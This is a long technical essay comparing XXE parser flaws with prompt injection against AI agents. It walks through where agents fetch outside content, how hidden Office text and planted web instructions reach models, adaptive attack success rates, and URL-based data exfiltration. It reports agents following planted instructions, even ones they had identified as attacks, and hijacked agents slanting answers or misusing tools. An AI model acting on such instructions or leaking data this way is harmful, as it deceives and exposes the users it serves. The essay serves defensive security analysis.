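Apache Tika, an open-source toolkit that extracts text from many file types, had a serious XXE flaw. A PDF can contain an interactive form written in XML, and in August 2025 Apache disclosed that a specially built form could make Tika read private data or send requests to internal servers (CVE-2025-54988). Apache issued a second notice in December (CVE-2025-66516) because the faulty code was in Tika's core, not in the PDF module that the first notice had named. People who had updated only the PDF module were still exposed.

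LangChain, a widely used framework for building language model applications, had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-6984, in a component that imports notes from the note-taking app Evernote. The component used lxml without turning off external entities, so a malicious notes file could expose files on the machine that imported it. Heimes had already described this gap in lxml's protection.

In both cases the attack happens before the model reads anything. The extractor automatically fetches the private file and adds its contents to the document's text, which may then enter the model's context. If the attacker can upload documents to a public service and ask questions about them, an ordinary request for a summary may return the private text. Training the model to resist planted instructions would not prevent this, because the attack doesn't hijack the model.

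A parser setting is the right defence here, as it is in a purchasing system. Anyone who runs an agent should therefore check the software that prepares its documents, even if the model never handles XML.

### When a model writes the XML

A model can also write XML that another system parses. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a company that puts a chatbot in front of an old system that accepts only XML. An employee asks in plain language for a new user profile, and the model writes the XML request. An attacker could ask for the same thing and tell the model to declare an external entity in the request. If the old system's parser resolves external entities, it would open the file or address that the attacker chose.

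They constructed this scenario by analogy with documented attacks of other kinds and did not test it, so we don't know how often current models would comply. Their experiment tested a model with a tool for opening addresses. But each step in the scenario is technically ordinary. The company might also have left its old parser unprotected because it assumed that only trusted software would send it XML.

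The weakness is still in the parser, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian stress, and it can be fixed there. A parser set to reject every DOCTYPE would reject the request however the attacker got the model to write it. The company could also have the model supply only the name, role and department, and let ordinary code assemble the XML, which would treat an entity's name in one of those fields as plain characters.

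### Four conditions that made the fix complete

A parser setting can stop XXE attacks completely because of four features of the problem:

1. The harm needs a fetch. A parser cannot disclose a file it never opens or misuse an internal server it never contacts. Entity bombs do not meet this condition, which is why parsers need separate limits on expansion.

2. Fixed code makes the fetch. The parser applies the same rule to every document, and no wording in a document can persuade it to make an exception. Code can have errors, as the libxml2 flaw showed, but a programmer can find and correct them, and the correction then works every time.

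3. Few users need the feature. Most programs that receive XML from outsiders work perfectly well without external entities, so developers could turn them off by default. Where people do rely on outside files, the change is harder. One PHP user reported that the old switch broke a web service client, because the description of the service imported a schema from another file. Java's long wait for a stricter default has the same cause.

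4. The text that remains gives no orders. Suppose the supplier's catalogue contains both an external entity and the sentence telling AI assistants to call the chair the cheapest. A strict parser may reject the whole file, while one that only skips external entities will pass the sentence on unchanged. The purchasing program then stores it in the description field, next to the chair's dimensions, and does nothing else with it.

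## Where an AI agent follows references, and who decides

A parser setting can stop XXE attacks partly because fixed code makes every fetch. An agent system can follow references at five points between receiving a document and showing an answer. Fixed code makes the request automatically at four of them, but at the other, the model decides whether to call a tool.

| Point | What triggers the fetch | Whose access it uses | Can one setting turn it off? | What the user loses |
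|---|---|---|---|---|
| File conversion | Software turns a document into text | The machine that runs the converter | Sometimes, but a converter may have several | Linked pictures, templates and shared text |
| Previews before the answer | An address appears in a message | The preview service, or an app with its own login | Usually, within one product | Titles, descriptions and thumbnails |
| Includes | A program loads its instructions or a tool's description | The user's computer or the agent's server | Usually, within one program | Shared instructions and definitions |
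| Model-chosen fetch | The model calls a tool with an address | The tool, sometimes with a stored login | Yes, if no other tool can reach the network | Any page that nobody supplied in advance |
| Display of the answer | A chat program shows an address that the model wrote | The reader's device or the chat company's servers | Rarely, because sender, administrator and reader may have separate settings | Images and link previews |

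### File conversion

Word and Excel files are ZIP archives of XML documents and media, which a converter usually turns into text before the model reads them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond the Editing Canvas* that records called relationships connect the parts, such as the main text of a Word document and its styles. A relationship can also point outside the archive, for example to a linked picture or a template on a web server. If the converter follows that relationship, or resolves an external entity in one of the XML parts, it requests the outside resource with the access of the machine it runs on.

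Many converters have no reason to follow external references. Liu and colleagues describe them as partial parsers, built for purposes such as speed or capturing a lot of text, that do not fully reproduce what Word or Excel would show. However, some pipelines convert files with LibreOffice, a complete office suite. Developers therefore have to check how their converter handles linked content.

Even a single converter can have separate settings for different kinds of access. Docling, an open-source tool that prepares documents for language models, has a `fetch_images` option for web pages that controls whether it retrieves pictures, either from the web or from local files. Docling's *PDF backend options* lists a separate option for remote resources that a PDF refers to. Both are off by default. Docling's *Advanced options* describes another option that lets the converter send work to outside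 services, such as cloud text recognition, and users have to turn it on explicitly. This option does not follow references in the document, but anyone who wants a converter that never uses the network has to check it too. Another converter, all2md, also leaves remote fetching off unless a user enables it.

These defaults have little effect on most answers, since a question about a document's main text seldom depends on a linked picture. But they don't guarantee that the model reads what the user sees. An Excel cell can store both a formula and an earlier result. Excel recalculates the formula when it opens the file, but a converter that cannot calculate formulas may read the stored result. An attacker can exploit this difference without any outside request. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the user sees 57,299, while the model receives 92,874, a number the attacker planted in the file.

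### Previews before the answer

Many chat programs turn a web address into a small card with the page's title, a description and perhaps a picture. Slack calls this unfurling. According to Slack's *Unfurling links in messages*, its servers have to fetch every URL in a message to find out what kind of content it leads to. They then look for metadata, descriptive information that a page supplies for programs to read.

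A preview of this kind normally contains only what a public visitor could see. But a company can install an app that supplies previews for its own website, and that app may have access to private pages. Slack warns that everyone in the channel can see the preview, even if only one person had to log in to produce it. Slack can also notify the app when a user pastes a link into the message box, before the user sends the message.

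Slack makes its previews for people, but an agent's software can put the same material in the model's context. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes a test agent that works this way. When the user asks for a summary of a page, fixed code retrieves the page and adds its title, description and other text to the context before the model replies. Lan and colleagues call an instruction that arrives this way an implicit prompt injection, because the user neither requests nor sees the metadata containing it. Their agent, which used a small model, leaked data in about 89% of 480 runs.

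Turning previews off would have kept unrequested metadata out of the context. But the user in this experiment had asked for a summary, so the model would still have needed to read the page, and an attacker could also plant instructions in its main text. The setting matters more when someone only mentions an address in passing, because a preview then adds a stranger's text to the conversation although nobody wanted the page opened.

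### Includes in instruction files and schemas

Coding agents usually begin by reading a file of instructions about the project, such as how to run its tests. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a developer can import another file into this one by writing `@` followed by the file's path. The program then loads both files into the context. Imported files can import more files, up to four steps deep. Such an import closely resembles an external entity, since in both cases fixed code recognises a piece of syntax and loads the content it points to.

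Claude Code runs on the developer's computer and can read files that the author of a shared project cannot, so it asks for approval the first time a project's instructions import something from outside the working folder. If the developer declines, those imports stay off, and the agent works without any shared rules they contained. Claude Code also does not follow certain shortcuts from instruction files to network locations, because just looking up a path that appears to be a local file can send a request to another machine.

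OpenCode, another coding agent, can load instructions from the web. According to OpenCode's *Instructions*, a configuration file can list web addresses, which the program fetches when it loads the configuration. If an address does not respond within five seconds, OpenCode either skips it or keeps the text it last fetched. Remote instructions are convenient for a team that shares one set of rules, but whoever controls the address can change the agent's instructions without editing the project.

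The same notation can leave the decision to code in one product and to the model in another. OpenCode's *Rules* says that OpenCode does not automatically process file references inside AGENTS.md, its main instruction file. Developers can tell the model in ordinary words to open the files when it needs them. Similarly, if a Claude Code instruction file merely asks the model to read another file, the model sees that file only if it decides to open it. The reference alone doesn't show whether a parser-style setting would stop the file from being read.

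An agent can also combine the two ways of deciding. In OpenCode, when the model chooses to read a file in a subfolder, fixed code loads any instruction files between that file and the workspace. Prompt templates, reusable requests with gaps for a program to fill, can also include other files before the model reads anything.

Tool descriptions can contain references too. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools. It uses JSON Schema, a format for describing data, to specify what a tool accepts. For example, a schema for a chair-ordering tool might require a product number and a quantity. A schema can also use the keyword `$ref` to reuse a definition from somewhere else, including a web address.

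The July 2026 version of the protocol treats such references much as a well-configured XML parser treats external entities. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) prohibits software from automatically fetching a `$ref` that leads to a network address. A program may offer this as an option, but it must be off by default and should have an allow-list or at least refuse private network addresses. If a missing definition prevents validation, the program should reject the schema rather than accept any data. Otherwise, blocking the fetch could remove a restriction that the definition contained. The protocol also recommends limits on complex schemas that could overload the program checking them. XML parsers limit entity expansion for the same reason.

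A flaw in an agent library from the FrontMCP project had shown a few months earlier why such a rule was needed. MITRE's *CVE-2026-39885* (2026) describes how the library fetched every `$ref` in an OpenAPI specification, a machine-readable description of a web service, at startup. A malicious specification could make it request internal network addresses or read local files. The US government's entry, NIST's *CVE-2026-39885* (2026), is dated 8 April and classifies the flaw as server-side request forgery. Version 2.3.0 fixed it. The flaw was close to an XXE vulnerability in another format, and because the fetch was hard-coded, changing the code was enough to stop it.

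### When the model calls a tool

With a page fetcher, the model decides whether to request an address. According to Anthropic's documentation for its fetch tool, Claude will open a page when a user gives its address and asks for a summary, but will answer a general question about good programming practice without fetching a page. If the user names a document without giving an address, the model can look for it with a search tool and then open the result.

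When an agent follows a reference, its access depends on the tool it uses. Docker's *Fetch Tool*, the documentation for a page fetcher for agents, explains that an operator can attach fixed login details to every request. A tool that controls a browser may have much broader access. *MCP Security Considerations* (2026), a draft posted to the Internet Engineering Task Force's document site, notes that some of these tools may use the profile of a browser on the user's machine. A hostile request could then reach internal services and accounts where the user is logged in.

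A fetch of this kind is more like a person clicking a link than a parser expanding an entity. A parser follows a fixed rule, while a person reads the link's label and decides whether the page would help. The model's choice also depends on its task and on the wording around the address. It will probably open the terms of sale if the buyer asks about the chair's warranty, but probably not if the buyer asks only about its height.

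This flexibility makes the tool useful, but it also lets a page influence the choice. The chair supplier could write that no comparison is complete without a certain page, which might persuade a person or a model to open it. In *MCP Security Considerations*, Mohiuddin argues that tools should never trust the addresses and other values in a model's calls, because anyone who can influence the text a model reads may be able to influence those values.

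The fetched text also arrives as a separate result instead of becoming part of the document, and the model can use it, ignore it or open another link from it. People browse the same way, and nobody can list in advance every page a task will require.

The comparison with a click is limited because people usually click on their own behalf, whereas an agent may open many pages for someone who isn't watching. The model also can only request an address. Fixed code carries out the request and can refuse it, as Anthropic's tool does when the address has not appeared in the conversation. A developer can also leave the tool out, and then no wording on a page can make the model use it, though an agent that can run commands may have other ways to reach the network.

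### Images and link previews in the answer

A model's answer can also contain references. If it includes a picture's address and the chat program displays it as an image, the reader's browser fetches the picture automatically. Fixed code makes this fetch, but the model chose the address, and planted text may have influenced that choice.

Link previews work similarly. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* points out that a preview makes the same type of network request as a click, without anyone clicking. The security company tested OpenClaw, an agent people can message through apps such as Telegram, and found that its default Telegram configuration allowed previews of links the agent wrote. A user can turn previews off in OpenClaw's configuration file. The link still works, but the reader then decides whether to open it.

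By default, Slack unfurls links in messages from apps as well as from people. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, described the danger for chatbots with access to private data and passed on Johann Rehberger's advice that apps can opt out. Slack now recommends in its documentation that developers consider disabling unfurls for messages from a language model. To do this, the app has to send two settings with the message, one for pages of text and one for pictures and videos.

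Programs that connect to tools may also load each tool's icon from an address its supplier provides. Under the Model Context Protocol, these programs are supposed to request icons without cookies or login details and check that each icon comes from the same origin as the tool's server. The program can then show icons without letting them send the user's browser to an unrelated site.

### Many settings, held by different companies

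Suppose the buyer's company runs its purchasing agent in Slack, converts documents with Docling and uses Anthropic's page fetcher. No single setting stops this system from fetching outside resources. The developer has to leave Docling's options off, leave the fetch tool out of requests to the model, and send both of Slack's settings with every answer. If the developer removes the fetch tool but forgets the Slack settings, Slack's servers will still request an address that appears in an answer, and the company may not see that request in its own network records.

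Administrators and users also control some of the settings. Slack's *Manage link previews* describes an option that lets administrators control previews of "work objects", such as files and tasks from other apps. Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences* explains how individual users can stop seeing linked images and text previews. The page describes this as a choice about what the user sees, so Slack's servers may still fetch the links after a user turns previews off.

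Even one company's software can apply different rules to the same request. Docker's fetch tool blocks private network addresses by default when it connects directly, but requests sent through Docker Desktop's proxy are subject to the proxy's own policy. PromptArmor argues that responsibility is divided in messaging too, with the messaging company having to provide a way to turn previews off and the agent's developer having to use it or pass the choice on to users.

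By default, Docling's fetching options are off, Slack's previews are on, and Anthropic's fetch tool is absent until a developer adds it. Each default makes sense for its product, because a converter can do most of its work without the network, while people expect a chat program to preview links. But a developer who accepts all three defaults hasn't decided which fetches the system will allow and which it will block.

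Writing "do not open outside links" in the agent's instructions does not solve this. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, the program enforces settings whatever the model decides, while instruction files influence the model but cannot guarantee its behavior. Such an instruction leaves the decision with the model, and it has no effect on a preview that Slack's servers make.

### The chair page at all five points

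Suppose the buyer uploads a saved copy of the supplier's page and also pastes the page's address into the chat. The agent then has the page even if every kind of fetching is off. The table shows what happens to the page's four parts at each point in the system, with fetching on and off.

| Point | DTD address | Photograph | Link to the terms | Sentence about the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File conversion | On or off: no request | On: the converter can download it. Off: at most its address or caption remains | On or off: no request | On or off: reaches the model in the page's text |
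| Previews before the answer | On or off: no request | On: the preview may download it. Off: no request | On or off: no request, because the preview is of the chair page | On: may arrive in the preview too. Off: still arrives in the upload |
| Includes | On or off: no request | On or off: no request | On or off: no request | On or off: still in the upload |
| Model-chosen fetch | On: possible, but the model has little reason to open it. Off: no request | On: possible if the tool accepts images. Off: no request | On: the model can read the terms. Off: it cannot | On or off: already in the context |
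| Display of the answer | On: a request only if the answer repeats the address. Off: no request | On: loads if the answer includes it. Off: the reader sees no picture | On: the chat program may preview it. Off: the reader sees a plain link | On or off: the model has already read it |

The DTD address hardly matters, because HTML parsers never request it and many converters remove it before the text reaches the model. Docker's fetch tool, for example, can return a page as plain text, Markdown (text with simple formatting marks) or the original HTML. Plain text would normally leave out the addresses of the DTD and the photograph but keep the sentence in the product description.

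If the supplier sent an XML version of the page, a converter that resolves external DTDs would request the address. Turning off external DTD resolution would prevent that request. The strictest parser setting rejects the whole file, which would also keep the sentence from the model, but then the model wouldn't get the chair's price and dimensions either.

Nothing happens in the includes row because the agent does not treat an ordinary product page as an instruction file. If a developer saved the page in a project and imported it into the agent's instructions, the sentence would enter the context at the start of every session, next to the developer's own rules.

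Turning off the page fetcher partly protects the buyer, because the model never reads any other instruction the supplier has planted in the terms of sale. But the model also can't tell the buyer how long the warranty lasts or who pays to return the chair.

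## Instructions that are already in the document

With all fetching turned off, the agent still reads the sentence on the chair page that tells AI assistants to call the chair the cheapest. A parser setting stops XXE attacks partly because they need a fetch, and partly because the program that receives the remaining text doesn't treat it as instructions. A planted instruction needs no fetch because it is already in the file, and a language model may act on it.

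### Why a sentence does nothing to a parser

A parser's grammar fixes what can make it act. In XML, a tag, a DOCTYPE line and an entity reference each begin with particular characters, and the parser runs the code for that construct when it reaches them. It passes everything else to the application as plain characters. The parser handles the sentence about the price the same way it would handle one about the height of the seat. Urgent or clever wording doesn't change this, because neither the parser nor the purchasing program processes the meaning of the words.

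A language model does use the meaning of the text. It produces its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token from all the text in its context, and its developers have trained it to do what people ask in ordinary language, so the buyer can request a comparison of three chairs without writing a program. The supplier's sentence is also in ordinary language, so the model may follow it too.

*AutoPI* (2026), a study of automated attacks on agents, represents the model's context as *C* = ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩, where *s* is the developer's instructions, *u* is the user's message, and *d* is everything the agent retrieves, such as web pages and tool output. The model should follow *s* and *u* and treat *d* only as data. An indirect prompt injection works when the model treats text *x*, planted in *d*, as an instruction.

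A parser would enforce such a rule with fixed code, whereas training only encourages a model to follow it. The rule also isn't quite what users want, since someone who asks an agent to fill in a form expects it to follow the directions printed on the form. The model therefore has to judge which instructions in a document belong to the user's task.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Programmers have dealt with a similar confusion in SQL, the language that programs use to query databases. Suppose the purchasing system lets staff search for suppliers by name, and its programmer builds each query by joining a fixed command to whatever the employee types. If someone types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database runs it as part of the command and may reveal or change records that this person isn't allowed to access.

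The standard remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately. The database then treats the name only as a name, whatever characters it contains.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that expecting a similar remedy for prompt injection is dangerous. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden a sentence asking for an interview. The prompt has no equivalent of the gap in the SQL query, because the recruiter's request and the CV both reach the model as text, and inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

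Developers can train a model to prioritize their own instructions, or mark the parts of its input that come from outside. David C thinks such measures are worthwhile, but they add a distinction that language models don't make themselves. Prompt injection may therefore never be completely fixable in the way SQL injection is. The article recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone with fewer privileges can manipulate into misusing its own. Developers should limit what the model can do, and they may need to do without one if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

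This is a good argument that nothing in a model's design guarantees the separation, but it leaves open how closely training can approximate that guarantee. Hijack rates vary widely among models that all work by predicting tokens, so a model can learn to ignore many planted instructions. But this learned tendency can fail on wording that nobody has tried, whereas a parameterised query keeps data separate from commands for every input.

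XXE attacks are in one respect even easier to stop than SQL injection. An XML parser never treats ordinary text as an entity declaration. The declaration is a real command that the XML format lets outsiders write, and a parser can reject it because it always appears inside a DOCTYPE, which has only one spelling. But attackers can reword an English instruction in endless ways, so David C warns against relying on filters for known phrases. The chair supplier's sentence might pass such a filter without any rewording, because it reads like ordinary sales copy.

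### Hidden text in Office files

A person who checks a document before giving it to an agent may not see everything the agent will read. Liu and colleagues showed how a person can see one number in an Excel cell while a model reads another, and they looked for similar differences throughout the Office formats.

They had a language model go through the formats' specifications, which produced 639 candidate constructions. They built small test files from these and kept the constructions for which Office displayed only harmless text while at least one converter extracted the planted text. After they removed duplicates and cases outside their scope, 21 remained: twelve in Excel, eight in Word and one in PowerPoint. Each of the 13 converters they tested extracted planted text from at least one.

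The main experiment put each construction into ten realistic documents based on financial reports. Every document was sent ten times to each of four APIs, the interfaces that let programs use a model, for a total of 8,400 trials. GLM 5.2 presented the planted item as a fact from the document in 48% of trials, the lowest rate, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 76%, the highest. No model produced the item in 840 trials with matching documents that lacked it. The percentages give equal weight to all 21 constructions, so they do not estimate how often real documents mislead a model.

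The conversion software mattered more than the choice of model. Three Claude models of very different ability read files through the same software and were exposed to the same 16 constructions. A single model, GLM 5.2, returned planted text from five more constructions through its website than through its API.

The planted items were false facts, such as a wrong figure or an invented liability. The experiment shows that text the user cannot see reaches the model, which must happen before a hidden instruction can work. It does not show that models obey hidden instructions, because a model that repeats a figure from a file is doing what the user asked. Blocking outside requests would not have helped, because the planted text was inside the file.

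Removing every construction of this kind would also damage ordinary documents. Liu and colleagues checked 4,263 ordinary Office files and found at least one such construction in 17.5% of them, often for routine purposes such as describing a picture. Sixteen of the 21 constructions each appeared in fewer than 2% of files or in none, so warning about those would be practical.

### Planted instructions on the public web

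Khodayari and colleagues provide the most detailed public count of planted instructions in use. They searched for 3,963 phrasings and found 31,206 matches, which they checked by grouping and manual review. They confirmed 15,387 of these, about half, as planted instructions. The others were something else, such as tutorials on prompt injection.

Most of those came from an October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The confirmed cases in the snapshot were on 9,676 pages, about eight per million addresses searched. The site's operator had supplied 81% of them. Most of the others were in material, such as job advertisements, that companies or individuals had posted on a larger platform.

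The instructions had a variety of aims. Some had more than one, so the rows below add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop the reuse of personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
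| Promote a product, source, review or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or the system's own instructions | 13 | 10 |

Many of the authors were evidently trying to keep automated visitors off their sites. Attempts to steal data were very rare, although a search for known phrases would miss a careful attacker.

Of the 15,387 instructions, 7,887 were in response headers, 7,216 were in the response body, and 284 were in files that describe a whole site to search engines and other programs. A person using a browser would not have seen about 87% of the instructions. An agent needed only the original response to receive an instruction, but instructions in headers reach a model only if the page fetcher passes headers on.

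Few of the instructions called for another request. The closest category, traps that tell an AI agent to contact an outside address or reveal itself by some other action, contains 598 instructions, less than 4% of the total. However, Khodayari and colleagues counted each instruction on the page where it appeared, so their figures don't show how many an agent would have reached only by following a link.

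They also tested whether the instructions worked. They gave 13 models 100 pages, each with a different planted instruction and in four forms, and asked for a summary. The models followed the instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% for HTML, and it reached 8% for small models on plain text. HTML often contains signs that a sentence was hidden from human readers, and converting the page to plain text removes them. The conversion also removes most external references, so it can reduce unwanted fetches but make a hijack more likely.

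Part of HTML's apparent advantage comes from failed runs, however. HTML pages are much longer than their plain text, and 20.3% of the HTML runs ended in an error because the page was too long for the model.

Google (2026) searched several monthly versions of Common Crawl, sorted the matches with its Gemini model and had people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to influence search summaries, notices meant to turn AI agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Most were unsophisticated. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so it could have grown from a very small base.

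Public archives leave out email, private documents and most social media. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a more direct source, the pages that a browser agent in everyday use had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Automatic filters picked out about 1.1 million suspicious pages. Three language models then examined each page twice, and 58,036 pages received at least four of six votes for containing a planted instruction. Agents therefore encounter planted instructions during ordinary work, even if such pages are a tiny part of the web.

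### How often current models comply

Researchers measure resistance to prompt injection with test cases that pair a user's task with an attacker's goal. After the agent finishes, a program usually checks whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. The attack success rate is the percentage of cases in which it did. This excludes cases where the agent acts on an injected instruction but doesn't complete what the attacker wanted.

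Newer models resist many attacks that worked on older ones. In the Claude Opus 5 system card, a July 2026 report on the model's tests, Anthropic wrote that its largest gains in agent safety were in resistance to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's own software. It also reports that in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8.

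Results can vary greatly with the setting, even for one model. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

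If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.178, that chance would reach about 79% after eight attempts. The actual attacks needed many more attempts to reach that level, which suggests that they succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost always failed in others. The success rate for a single attempt is therefore a poor guide to how often a determined attacker will succeed.

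TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported low failure rates in OpenAI's tests when someone typed an attack into the chat, but higher rates when the attack came through tools and outside content, as it would on the chair page.

Comparisons between companies are difficult. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another Gray Swan test, which uses 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal agents. An attacking program called Shade plants an instruction where an outsider could put text, and the model under test continues the session from there. The attack succeeds if the model achieves the attacker's goal in its next turn. The report advises caution in comparing scores because Shade was trained against Claude models and a model may behave oddly when it takes over another model's session.

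A bigger problem with many tests is that the planted text never changes, but a real attacker can revise it after each failure. Chen and colleagues measured the difference on 1,024 tasks, starting with instructions from their collection and allowing up to 64 attempts per task. The table gives rounded attack success rates in percent.

| Model running the agent | Original text | After revision | After revision: change the answer | After revision: change data or settings |
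|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 31 | 41 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65 | 81 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 79 | 86 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 93 | 97 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0 | 94 | 98 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9 | 95 | 97 | 90 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95 | 97 | 91 |

GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 looked equally safe against the original text, but revised text succeeded far more often against Kimi K2 than against GPT-5.5. A model's resistance to instructions already on the web is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to an attacker who keeps revising them. Chen and colleagues did not run this test on the newest models in their study, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may do better.

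Defences added around a model have had the same problem. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that in research from autumn 2025, attackers who revised their text raised success rates against twelve popular defences from nearly 0% to over 90%. It also found that the only reproducible open-source attacker of this kind had a very low success rate, even against older models. A defence may therefore score well only because it was tested against a weak attacker.

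People can be more inventive than automated attackers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a large public competition whose organisers and co-authors included people from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, human competitors consistently got past the defences of leading models.

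These tests may overstate the danger because an attacker in a laboratory can see how the agent reacted and try again from the same starting point, while the chair supplier can't watch the buyer's agent. But the supplier could practise on a publicly available agent before changing the page.

*INFUSE* (2026) covers 19 models and 41,824 attack runs on long tasks. It concludes that greater capability does not by itself make a model robust, and that models rarely refuse a planted instruction openly.

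Models can also recognise an attack and still follow it. Chen and colleagues asked models to classify pages and, in a separate test, to carry out a user's task on the same pages. In 74% of cases where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model had identified the page as an attack when asked to classify it. Sonnet 5 both identified the attack and followed the instruction on 19.74% of pages. That is much higher than the 2.1% attack success rate against it for unrevised text, probably in part because the judge here counted any response that followed the instruction, while the 2.1% includes only responses that met the attacker's goal.

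A separate detector could screen pages before the agent reads them, but many harmless pages contain instructions, such as button labels and help text. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate of the general models Chen and colleagues tested as detectors, wrongly flagged about 14 to 15% of harmless pages. A small detector they trained for this task wrongly flagged 1.35% to 7.40%, depending on the form of the page.

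Companies that build these systems do not expect to eliminate prompt injection soon. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, wrote that it is not a problem one solves and moves on from. The results for Opus 5 show real progress, but a low attack success rate is not a guarantee like the one a parser setting provides.

### Harm without an outside request

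In the tests with revised text, attacks that only changed the agent's answer succeeded more often against all seven models than attacks that changed data or settings. For Sonnet 5, the success rates were about 41% and 8%. Changing an answer requires no further request once the page has arrived, so a ban on fetching is least useful against the attacks that succeeded most often.

A slanted summary, such as the false claim about the chair's price, is the simplest case. When Wang and colleagues extended their shopping experiment to longer conversations, the assistant kept pursuing the supplier's aim and adapted its arguments to the customer's objections. It used the customer's private details to do so, but the supplier never received them, so a tool that looks for data leaving the system would have found nothing wrong.

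Instructions already in a document can also alter reviews and assessments. Khodayari and colleagues found 502 instructions that demanded a positive review and 48 that promoted a job candidate. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Tomazini and colleagues in which hidden text in a Word manuscript changed chatbots' recommendations in simulated medical peer review. When an editor uploads such a manuscript, the hidden text comes with it, so blocking web requests would not protect the review.

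A hijacked agent can also misuse its other tools. Suppose the purchasing agent can place orders and edit supplier records in the company's systems. A planted instruction could lead it to order the wrong chair or mark the supplier as approved, without opening any address from the page. Google found websites with instructions to delete all the files on a user's computer, though it thought these attempts were unlikely to succeed. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker could do anything the agent's tools allow.

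### What refusing to fetch does prevent

Refusing to fetch still reduces the number of instructions that reach a model. An agent that can read only uploaded files will not encounter the pages in these surveys unless someone uploads one. A company that uses an agent to summarise the company's contracts benefits substantially from this restriction and loses little, because the agent doesn't need the web for that work.

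When an uploaded document contains links, the setting also keeps out anything planted on the linked pages, such as the chair's terms of sale, where a human reviewer is less likely to look. Google found one website that tried to lure AI agents to a second page that never stops sending text, apparently to waste their resources. An agent that can't open the second page avoids this, even if the model tries to follow the link.

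A saved file also stays the same after someone has checked it, whereas a web page can change at any time. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues looked again for 4,608 instructions that had been in ordinary page elements the previous October, and about a third had disappeared. Some of the pages may instead have shown different content to an automated browser. A reviewer could likewise miss an instruction that a site adds after the review or shows only to AI agents.

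Turning off link previews has a similar benefit. Khodayari and colleagues found 221 instructions in page metadata, many of them in the fields that chat programs use for previews.

These benefits shrink when the task requires web access. A company may let its agent open only approved sites, but people other than a site's owner can often post on it. Chen, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *IPI-proxy*, point to wiki pages, comment fields and components from other companies, which can all change after the company has approved the site. The agent can then receive a planted instruction from an address that the rules correctly allowed.

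Refusing to fetch outside resources is most useful when someone has reviewed and saved the document, but hidden text in Office files makes it less useful even then. The document may look harmless in Word or Excel, so reviewers would need to check the text that the converter passes to the model.

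## Data that leaves through a requested address

Leaking data through a URL requires an outside request, as an XXE attack does. A tool that refuses to make that request can therefore stop the leak even after a planted instruction has hijacked the model. A false answer, however, can reach the buyer without any outside request.

### How an address carries data

Suppose the buyer asks what delivery would cost, and the agent requests this made-up address on the supplier's site:

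`https://chairs.example/delivery?town=Leeds`

The page fetcher uses the name `chairs.example` to find the server, then sends that server everything after the name as text. The part before the question mark usually identifies a page, and the part after it usually contains values for that page to use. From this text, the supplier learns that someone is interested in delivery to Leeds.

Whoever runs a server decides what its addresses mean. The supplier doesn't need a separate page for every town and can set the server to accept any text in place of a town's name, so it would accept an email address or a line from a contract as easily as "Leeds". Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it hides the text after the server's name from others on the network but not from the supplier's server, which has to read it.

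The data travels in the request, so the reply makes no difference. If the address was supposed to lead to a picture, the buyer might see a broken image and ignore it, and software that scans replies for harmful content would find nothing wrong.

The address alone also doesn't show whether a request is a leak. If the buyer asked for the delivery cost, the supplier needs to know the town. But if the agent sent the town only because of a sentence planted in the product description, the identical request is a leak.

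Besides page fetches, images and links, data can leave through tools that send or publish something, according to Microsoft's (2025) account of its defences against indirect prompt injection. An observer can even learn the answer to a yes-or-no question from whether a tool call happened, though this reveals very little at a time.

### The same kind of leak from an XML parser

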